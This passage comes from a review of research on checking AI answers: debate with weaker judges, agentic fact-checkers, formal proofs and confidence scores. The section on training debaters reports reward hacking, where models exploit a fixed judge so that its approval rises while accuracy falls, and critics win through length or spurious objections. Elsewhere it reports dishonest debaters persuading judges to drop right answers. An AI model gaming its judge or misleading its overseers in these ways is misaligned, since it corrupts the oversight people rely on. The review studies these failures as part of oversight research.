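|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between judging with no help and judging with the story. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations. Letting the judge ask the debaters questions did not improve accuracy.

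The adviser is a weak baseline because a real assistant would not be wrong half the time. The comparison with no help also favors debate, since any reliable quotation helps a judge who hasn't read the story.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the result depends on the hidden text. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four models as judges. On the three sets with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than without help. But all four did better when given the article than with debate.

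On the five text-only sets where nothing was hidden from the judge, which included mathematics, logic and science, debate helped GPT-3.5 as a judge and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged better without debate. Gemma 7B may not have been capable enough to make use of the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so their arguments gave it less new information.

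In another experiment, a model defended the answer it would choose itself. On the hidden-article questions, that answer was right 88% of the time, so a judge who accepted every answer would be 88% accurate without identifying any false ones. Judges with a single adviser behaved somewhat like this, accepting most of its answers whether right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Overall accuracy on these questions was higher with the single adviser, so debate can lower accuracy even when it helps judges catch errors.

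With more recent models, debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which involves finding the rule behind a pattern of coloured grids. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this judge with one that heard only the solver, using macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions so that a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

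| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own after the critic's argument. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can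 measure both conditions before relying on debate.

In the successful pairs, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, so if the critic is trustworthy, its own verdict would do nearly as well as the judge's. The judge matters when the critic might be dishonest, which this experiment didn't test.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three rounds, with no hidden text and no tool to verify quotations. The 507 human participants, who weren't experts, chose a statement and rated their confidence, read one debate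 or questioned one adviser, and then chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever been built.

In the main debate group of 92 people, the number of right answers rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). With one adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started unusually low, and with only 92 people, its final accuracy alone is compatible with guessing. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Pooling all three groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, which is smaller than the main group's rise but better supported.

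The table shows the accuracy of six of the model judges, which received no instruction to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The study's title is accurate about improvement but could mislead someone choosing a judge, because all six models were more accurate than the people before debate, and five still were after it. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so debate could add little and the dishonest side could talk them out of right answers.

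The researchers also told some model judges to hold a true or false general belief. When the belief was false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These judges were told both to keep their perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so the results may partly measure how they resolved that conflict.

Human judges therefore seem to gain most from debate where they know little, while a small model can become much less accurate as a judge when it can't evaluate the arguments. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, also helped, with group accuracy rising from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the human judges brought no further improvement.

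### The judge's probability as a confidence score

If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 after a debate, that probability can be used as a confidence score for A. If the judge gives only verdicts, the score can be the share of repeated judgments that favor A. Either score only compares the answers under debate. If A and the opposing answer B are both false, their probabilities still sum to 1 unless the judge can reject both.

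In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Keeping only judgments with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and gave 94% accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74%, and a cut-off of 85 gave only 75%, so even very confident judges were often wrong. That study's scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so 85 wasn't strictly a probability.

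Persuasive skill can distort the score because the judge sees the arguments and has to infer the truth from them. Khan and colleagues model this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to rate their strength. If the debater with the right answer has rating E₁ and its opponent E₂, the chance that the judge chooses the right answer is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Suppose that defending the truth gives a debater a 100-point Elo advantage. Between equally skilled debaters, the right answer wins 64% of the time. If the dishonest debater is 200 points more skilled, the right answer wins only 36% of the time. If the two then swap sides, it wins 85% of the time, for an average of 60% across both arrangements. Using copies of one model and swapping sides therefore removes much of the distortion caused by unequal skill, but doesn't help if a particular falsehood is easier to defend than the truth.

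In Khan and colleagues' debates, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the correct side more than the incorrect one. When the judge heard only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser made the judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found only a small benefit from stronger debaters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied people talking to one model and found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. False claims were less persuasive only when the person was already confident in the truth. An unsure judge therefore can't rely on the truth sounding better, and needs a second debater who can expose the error.

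Model judges add their own biases. GPT-4-Turbo favored longer arguments, sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, and was consistently overconfident. In some cases, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict, even though it gave more than 98% confidence both times.

### Training debaters against a judge

Models can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses when the judge's score is used as a training reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The reward was the share of favourable votes out of eight from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Without debate, the votes became more favourable while the solutions became less accurate. With debate, in which the same model also learned to criticise solutions,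 the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions. The same paper describes a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Training can therefore make the judge's score more or less reliable, depending on whether it is easier for the critic to expose errors or to exploit the judge.

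### Quotations or arguments?

Much of debate's early success probably came from quotations. Khan and colleagues tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Debaters who didn't have to quote could invent a version of the story that fitted their answer. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results fit this explanation, since the clear benefit of debate appeared when the debaters could quote a text that the judge did not have.

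Elasky and colleagues provide the best evidence that argument can also help, because their judges already had the whole problem. But the useful critiques pointed to something the judge could check, such as an input that made a program fail or an example grid that broke the proposed rule. Carro and colleagues' human judges improved without verified quotations, though these judges may have learned new facts from the debaters as well as weighing their reasoning.

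The evidence for long exchanges is weaker. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit, and adding rebuttals made no measurable difference. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did best after one or two rounds. Longer debates may matter more in training. In the 2026 experiments with Gemini, an extra round during training compensated for a weaker judge. For checking a single answer, one independent critique that gives the judge something specific to verify takes less computation than a long debate.

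## How well can agents check an answer against outside evidence?

In agentic verification, the checking model gathers evidence itself, whereas the judge of a debate depends on the evidence that the debaters choose to show. The checking model plans steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a program it can run. Because the evidence comes from outside the model that answered, it can expose a false answer even if that model gives the same answer every time. The check fails if the evidence is missing or wrong, or if the checking model misreads it.

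### From a long answer to a score

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911. She died in 1936." The last date is wrong, because she died in 1934. A typical checker takes seven steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims, here five.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so "She died in 1936" becomes "Marie Curie died in 1936".
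3. It writes search queries for each claim.
4. It retrieves pages or short extracts from them.
5. A language model judges whether the retrieved text supports the claim.
6. If the evidence is insufficient, the checker searches again, up to a limit.
7. It combines the verdicts, usually by taking the share of claims with support.

If everything works, four of the five claims have support and the score is 0.80. A single slip can change it, and so can the choice of rule in the last step:

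| Step | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The birthplace appears twice in the list of claims | 0.83 |
| Rewrite | "She won it in 1911" names neither the person nor the prize, so the checker finds no support | 0.60 |
| Query | A search for "Curie Paris" returns only pages about her husband Pierre, who was born there | 0.60 |
| Retrieve | The only page found covers just the two prizes | 0.40 |
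| Judge | The judge accepts a page that mentions Curie and 1936 in another connection | 1.00 |
| Search again | A second search finds a page with the same wrong date | 1.00 |
| Combine | The program accepts an answer only if every claim has support | 0 |

Errors in splitting an answer into claims also occur in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that VeriScore, an automatic checker, treated bare song titles in a singer's biography as claims and labelled them supported, which inflated its scores. Repeated and irrelevant claims also inflated the scores.

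Even a perfect split of an answer into claims loses information about how the claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out this weakness for paragraphs where a name could refer to more than one person. If a biography mixes the lives of two people with the same name, each claim may be true of one of them, so the false biography can get a full score.

Splitting a text into smaller claims can save money without making the check more accurate. *PremiseCheck* (2026) breaks peer review comments into the premises they rest on and checks each premise. It was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 judging each comment whole, at about half the cost.

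### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this approach its standard form. For an answer y with a list of claims A and a trusted source C, the score is

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a],

where the sum runs over every claim a in A. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. It also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by saying less or by declining difficult prompts.

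Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly satisfy these assumptions. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%, though these systems are long out of date. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, the researchers also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's average score with an error below 2%. The average can be that accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out.

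SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of a fixed source. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites them, drops the irrelevant ones and searches for evidence on the rest. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, SAFE gave the same verdict as human annotators on 72% of 16,011 claims. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators.

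This result is weaker than it looks. In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the critic Gary Marcus objects to the word "superhuman" because the annotators were crowdworkers, not expert fact-checkers. The annotators, who came from the FActScore study, also had to use Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Nobody re-examined the claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed. If the 100 disagreements are typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all claims (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus an unknown number on which both made the same mistake. SAFE also supplies the labels that Yaldiz and colleagues use for long answers.

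*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison. It compares SAFE, FActScore and its own method, BAFE, with the majority verdict of three annotators who had full internet access and checked 786 claims from biographies. BAFE looks at Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Method | Evidence for each claim | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
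|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | up to five Google searches | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | one Wikipedia page, then one search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

More searching didn't improve the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and that short extracts without context could mislead the judge. Agreement alone doesn't show how many false claims each method caught, which matters when most claims are true.

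As measured by BAFE, the share of supported claims in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Comparisons of two models by this score should therefore use answers of roughly equal length.

### "Unsupported" does not mean "false"

Min and colleagues examined 30 of the PerplexityAI claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. It didn't mention another seven, including a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. The other ten included subjective statements, annotators' mistakes and a case in which Wikipedia contradicted itself.

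The researchers counted the seven absent claims as contradictions, reasoning that Wikipedia would have mentioned these facts if they were true. That is plausible for a major film role but not for a charitable donation. How much an absence should lower confidence depends on m, the chance that the source would mention the claim if it were true. If the claim has probability p before the search and the source never supports false claims, its probability after an unsuccessful search is

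p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + 1 − p].

If a claim has a prior probability of p = 0.7, failing to find it in a source that would mention 90% of such facts lowers the probability to 0.19, while failing to find it in a source that would mention 20% lowers it only to 0.65.

Checking claims against Wikipedia alone misses much of the evidence that supports them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked biographical claims against the person's Wikipedia article and against the web. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

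*LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by language models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the checker found true fell from 94% to 56%. The share it found false stayed below 2%, and the share it could not verify grew. Unverifiable claims can be false, so these results don't support the paper's conclusion that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. That drop could also reflect unverifiable claims rather than false ones, since less is written about obscure people.

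A checker should therefore report contradicted and unverified claims separately. If the sources had omitted Curie's date of death instead of contradicting it, her biography would still have scored 0.80, but the reader would have had much less reason to distrust the date.

### Agents that check research reports

Search agents now write long research reports, whose sentences often depend on evidence from several parts of a paper or from several papers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested checkers on 621 sentences from 15 such reports. Their own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, plans varied Google searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks detailed questions about each document, because a summary may omit a decisive detail. If the evidence is insufficient and the budget allows, it starts another round.

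| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | negligible |
| FIRE, which searches until it is confident | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | not reported |

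About 59% of the sentences had support, so a checker that accepted every sentence would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported sentences, probably because short extracts seldom contain the evidence for a technical claim. GPT-Researcher recognised 99% of them, but a third of the sentences it accepted had no support. Giving it a larger search budget raised the cost to $0.28 without improving accuracy.

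The labels may favour DeepFact-Eval because two of the three agents that helped revise them were versions of it. Specialists with PhD-level training first labelled the sentences alone, then revised their labels over three rounds in which the agents challenged them with evidence. The revisions did improve accuracy on a hidden set of sentences with known answers, from 60.8% to 90.9%. Most of those hidden sentences contained planted errors, so the first figure mainly reflects how often specialists overlook an error in a long report.

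DeepFact-Eval also did well on two older test sets, agreeing with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench. These figures rose to 94.7% and 93.0% after Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements. As with SAFE, re-examining only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it.

Search tools don't always raise accuracy on open-web claims. *OpenFC* (2026) tested how well systems classify claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. GPT-5.4 was right 61.5% of the time without tools and 55.9% with them. With tools, it caught 50% of refuted claims instead of 30%, but it became worse at recognising when the evidence was insufficient. Someone who mainly wants to catch false claims might still prefer the version with tools, although more of its refutations were mistaken.

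Better search methods can help agents check claims more accurately. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gave agents written skills based on how professional fact-checkers work. Accuracy on open-web claims rose from 54.5% to 60.1% for GPT-4o and from 56.4% to 62.9% for Qwen3.5-35B.

### Judging the same evidence

These scores depend on both finding evidence and judging it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested judgment alone by removing search. They took 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset in which annotators recorded the evidence about each claim as questions and answers. Each claim came with a packet that mixed its own evidence with items written for other claims. Every procedure received the same packet and assigned one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting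 evidence.

The simplest procedure used a single judge. Another took a majority vote of five readings, each with the evidence in a different order. A third, the Tribunal, divided the work among several roles. Two roles proposed quotations for or against the claim, and a program checked that the quotations were in the evidence packet. An auditor then judged what each quotation established, without seeing the proposer's interpretation. A fixed rule produced a verdict from the accepted findings, or an abstention if there were none.

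| Procedure | Right, out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 3,754 |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 3,824 |
| One judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 3,909 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B | 164 | 17,244 |
| Judge and Tribunal combined, Qwen 3.5 9B | 195 | about 21,000 |

The combined procedure used the Tribunal's verdict when there was one and the single judge's otherwise. It was about as accurate as the vote and cost slightly more. Both methods improved on the single judge, but the gains were small given that changing only the order of the evidence changed whether 8% of the answers were right. The Tribunal did poorly by itself because it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge got right.

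The larger models scored lower because they answered "not enough information" more often. Qwen 27B gave that answer on 151 claims and Qwen 9B on 93. On the remaining claims, Qwen 27B was right 81% of the time and Qwen 9B 75%. For example, one claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. Qwen 9B called the claim supported, as the annotators had, while the two larger models answered "not enough information" because the names were missing.

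That caution would be valuable in some uses, but the larger models lost many points for it because 70% of the claims in this sample were either supported or refuted. The researchers had also developed the judge's prompt with the 9B model, and they switched off reasoning in all the models. The result is a reason not to assume that a larger model is a better judge, but it is weak evidence about current frontier models that reason at length.

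The auditor was the most important part of the Tribunal. Changing the models that proposed quotations affected whether the verdict was right on 8% to 10% of claims, while changing the auditor's size did so on about 20%. A model's habits as a judge, such as reluctance, also carried over when it served as the auditor.

Stronger models still misread evidence they are given. In *LiveFact* (2026), when the supplied evidence contradicted a claim, GPT-5.2 recognised the contradiction in 83% of 1,390 cases. *SciTrue* (2026) had models compare scientific claims with tables and figures. Claude Fable 5 reached an F1 score of 86.3 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken detections. It scored 1.8 points lower on figures than on tables, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-30B scored 14.4 points lower.

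### When the checker has to search

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues from the same research group included search again. They checked 293 claims with Qwen 3.5 9B, first against small stores that held only the annotators' evidence, then against full collections of Wikipedia passages or archived web pages. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims about Wikipedia facts. The table gives accuracy for a single search and for an agent that chose its own searches.

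| Claims | Small store, one search | Full collection, one search | Full collection, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 51.6% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

The agent made between 7 and 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search. Its results are hard to distinguish from chance variation between runs, because a second run of the single search scored 66.0%, 51.6% and 38.0%. A 9B model may be too weak to direct a search, so stronger agents could gain more.

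On the Wikipedia claims, accuracy dropped only where the right verdict was "not enough information". On these 65 claims, the number of right verdicts from the single search fell from 49 to 14. Where evidence existed, the single search led to the right verdict on 101 of 128 claims in both settings. The full collection contained pages about the same subjects as the claims, and the judge treated them as decisive. Recognising evidence that is relevant but insufficient therefore matters more when a checker searches a larger collection.

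The archive was often missing pages that the annotators had cited for the AVeriTeC claims. It held all the cited pages for only 39 of 99 claims, and the search gave the judge all of them for only six. Other pages may contain the same facts, so a missing page didn't necessarily cause an error.

Complete evidence didn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In the small stores, 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted were labeled "not enough information", although the judge had all the evidence for 33 of them. For 15 of those 33, the judge itself returned "not enough information". For the other 18, a program meant to block ungrounded verdicts overrode the judge's verdict. One of the program's rules required extra checks for claims about what someone had said, and it treated the noun "states" as a verb in a claim about revenue that "goes to states".

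For another claim, that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the judge's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted it, but its verdict was "supported". A rule in the program detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Accuracy alone would not show that both the search and the reasoning had succeeded. A developer who records the evidence, the judge's reasoning, and its verdict before and after such rules are applied can see which part needs repair.

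In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the errors to search. Replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across the systems they tested, which included Llama 3.1 70B. On climate claims from social media, language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. However, small models trained only on the text of these claims outperformed the systems that used evidence, so the wording of the claims may reveal the answer.

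### Conflicts, copies and shared beliefs

Checkers handle disagreement between sources badly. In the fixed-evidence experiment, the right verdict for 45 claims was "conflicting evidence". Qwen 9B gave that verdict for seven of them, Qwen 27B and Gemma for one each, and the Tribunals for none. A score that counts only supporting passages ignores conflicts, so a claim with three passages for it and three against it can look well supported. To resolve a conflict, a checker has to compare the sources' dates, their access to the facts and their reasons for disagreeing.

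Sources can also agree because they copied one another. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and a web page would support it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One supporting page raises the probability to 0.80. Three independent supporting pages raise it to 0.98, because each multiplies the odds by 4, making them 64 to 1. If two of the three copied the first, the probability stays at 0.80. A checker that counts pages without tracing them to their origin will be overconfident, as will a vote among models that share errors.

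The verifier may also share the answerer's beliefs. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this indirectly by removing each claim's own evidence and leaving only evidence written for other claims. Qwen 9B still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference. Some of the remaining evidence may have been relevant, or the model may have answered from memory. A verifier that answers from memory can approve a misconception it shares with the answerer while appearing to rely on a source.

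This kind of mistake can happen even when the quotation is real. One claim in the experiment said that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A Tribunal refuted it by quoting an unrelated news item about "a prank website called React 365". The program could confirm that the quotation was in the packet, but not that it was relevant to the claim. A useful test is to run the checker once with the relevant evidence removed, because verdicts that stay the same don't depend on that evidence.

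A verifier from another developer may still make the same errors. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them, so neither would have corrected the other. Most of these shared errors were probably excessive caution, since about four fifths of Qwen 27B's wrong verdicts were "not enough information". Experts working with an agent had a similar problem in the study by Huang and colleagues. In the first round of revision, the expert and the agent were both initially wrong on 11% of the hidden sentences, and the experts corrected none of them.

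### Code tests and formal proofs

An agent can answer some questions by running code, without relying on any source. For example, a line of code that counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" returns 1, even if the model repeatedly answers 2 or 3. The result is reliable only if the code matches the question, because a program that counts the wrong letter also runs without error.

Passing tests are strong evidence that a longer program handles the cases they cover, but weaker evidence about other cases. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but is wrong about 1900. The rule fails in three years out of every 400, so a test on 100 randomly chosen years would miss the error about 47% of the time. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may leave out the exception for century years in both.

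A formal proof can cover every case. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or what any web page says. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released with a Lean version in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

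The proof checker checks whether the proof establishes the theorem as stated in Lean, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean users can therefore prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although this is false for ordinary subtraction. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

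Most claims in an ordinary answer can't be derived from axioms. To check the year of Marie Curie's death, for example, a checker has to find a reliable record of it.

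## Which methods do best when tested on the same questions?

When users can't check an answer with a program or a reliable record, they have to choose among imperfect confidence scores. Papers that introduce a method are a poor guide to which score is best, because the researchers who propose the method also pick the models, questions and rival methods used to test it. In June 2026, Wang and Zhang published a comparison of 24 text-only methods on the same questions.

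The study tested the methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, all weaker than today's leading models. Three of the four datasets contain open questions. TriviaQA covers trivia, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and CoQA consists of conversations about a passage. The fourth, TruthfulQA, is a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. The study used 50 questions from each dataset for tuning and another 500 for scoring the methods. The table gives average AUROC for 11 of the methods, including stated confidence from a single request and averaged over several requests.

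| Method | Model output per question | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one number | one answer | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| Stated confidence, two candidates | one answer | 0.746 | 0.800 |
| Stated confidence, full distribution | one answer | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| One number, averaged | five answers | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| Two candidates, averaged | five answers | 0.820 | 0.848 |
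| Full distribution, averaged | five answers | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Semantic entropy | five answers | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT | five answers | 0.783 | not tested |
| Collab, a discussion method | ten agents | 0.787 | 0.734 |
| ArgLLMs | a tree of arguments | 0.721 | 0.772 |
| DiNCo | five answers plus rival answers | 0.817 | not tested |
| SteerConf | five prompts | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| T3 | an explanation for each option | not tested | 0.858 |
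| UF | several answers and altered options | not tested | 0.856 |

### Averaging stated confidence

On open questions, stated confidence scored from 0.70 for verbal hedges to 0.77 for full distributions when the models gave it once. Averaging over five answers raised the range to 0.79 to 0.83. The eleven methods that measure only how much repeated answers differ scored between 0.76 and 0.78.

Averaging improved the accuracy of the answers much less. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 70.5% when the model stated its confidence as one number, and from 69.2% to 70.5% when it gave a full distribution. The average gain across the four forms of stated confidence was one percentage point. The extra answers helped identify errors but corrected few of them, as expected when a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

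The averaged score probably reflects both the model's stated confidence and how often its answers agree. Wang and Zhang average the stated confidences of answers with the same meaning, then pick the group with the highest average. They also say that a few inconsistent answers can noticeably lower the result, which suggests that disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose four of five answers are 1975, each with 90% confidence, and the fifth is 1980. Dividing the total confidence for 1975 by five gives 0.72, whereas dividing by the four answers that agree gives 0.90.

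The calibration results support this reading. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B was right about a quarter of the time and had an ECE of 0.64 with a single confidence number, which implies an average confidence of around 0.9. After averaging, its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of at most 0.60, which is too low to come from averaging only numbers near 0.9.

The benefit varied between models. The next table averages the AUROCs for the three sets of open questions.

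| Model | Semantic entropy | Full distribution, once | Full distribution, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.717 | 0.817 | 0.809 |

With GPT-5-mini, one stated distribution did as well as five and much better than semantic entropy. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which makes it harder to recognise answers with the same meaning. Consistent with this, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and agreement both improved with more samples, but agreement still performed worse.

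GPT-5-mini's small loss from averaging may be due to chance. It comes entirely from CoQA, where the model got only 28 of 500 questions wrong, so moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.036.

Averaging can also make good calibration worse. When GPT-5-mini gave a single confidence score on CoQA, its ECE was 0.010, and averaging raised it to 0.108. The model's confidence was already about right, so lowering it whenever one sample differed made it too low. Averaging helped calibration most where models were badly overconfident.

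### Discussion and combined methods

In Collab, five agents with assigned roles propose answers, five more evaluate and discuss them, and the final score is the average confidence in the winning answer. Collab did better than semantic entropy on open questions, but its AUROC was 0.02 lower than that of one number averaged over five independent answers. Its accuracy was also lower, at 68.7% compared with 70.5%. Wang and Zhang think the majority may have swayed agents with minority answers, which would fit the results of debate experiments.

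ArgLLMs did no better than asking the model for one number, even though it builds a tree of arguments. Wang and Zhang suggest that some arguments concerned minor points and that the model was overconfident when it rated their strength. The formula then carried that overconfidence into the final score.

DiNCo and SteerConf are the best methods that combine stated confidence with agreement. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC on open questions, but it was only 0.001 above the averaged full distribution. BSDetector also combines the two signals but scored only 0.776. It gives agreement 70% of the weight and the rest to a self-check with three possible values, correct, incorrect and not sure. A self-check this coarse may help less than confidence stated as a percentage.

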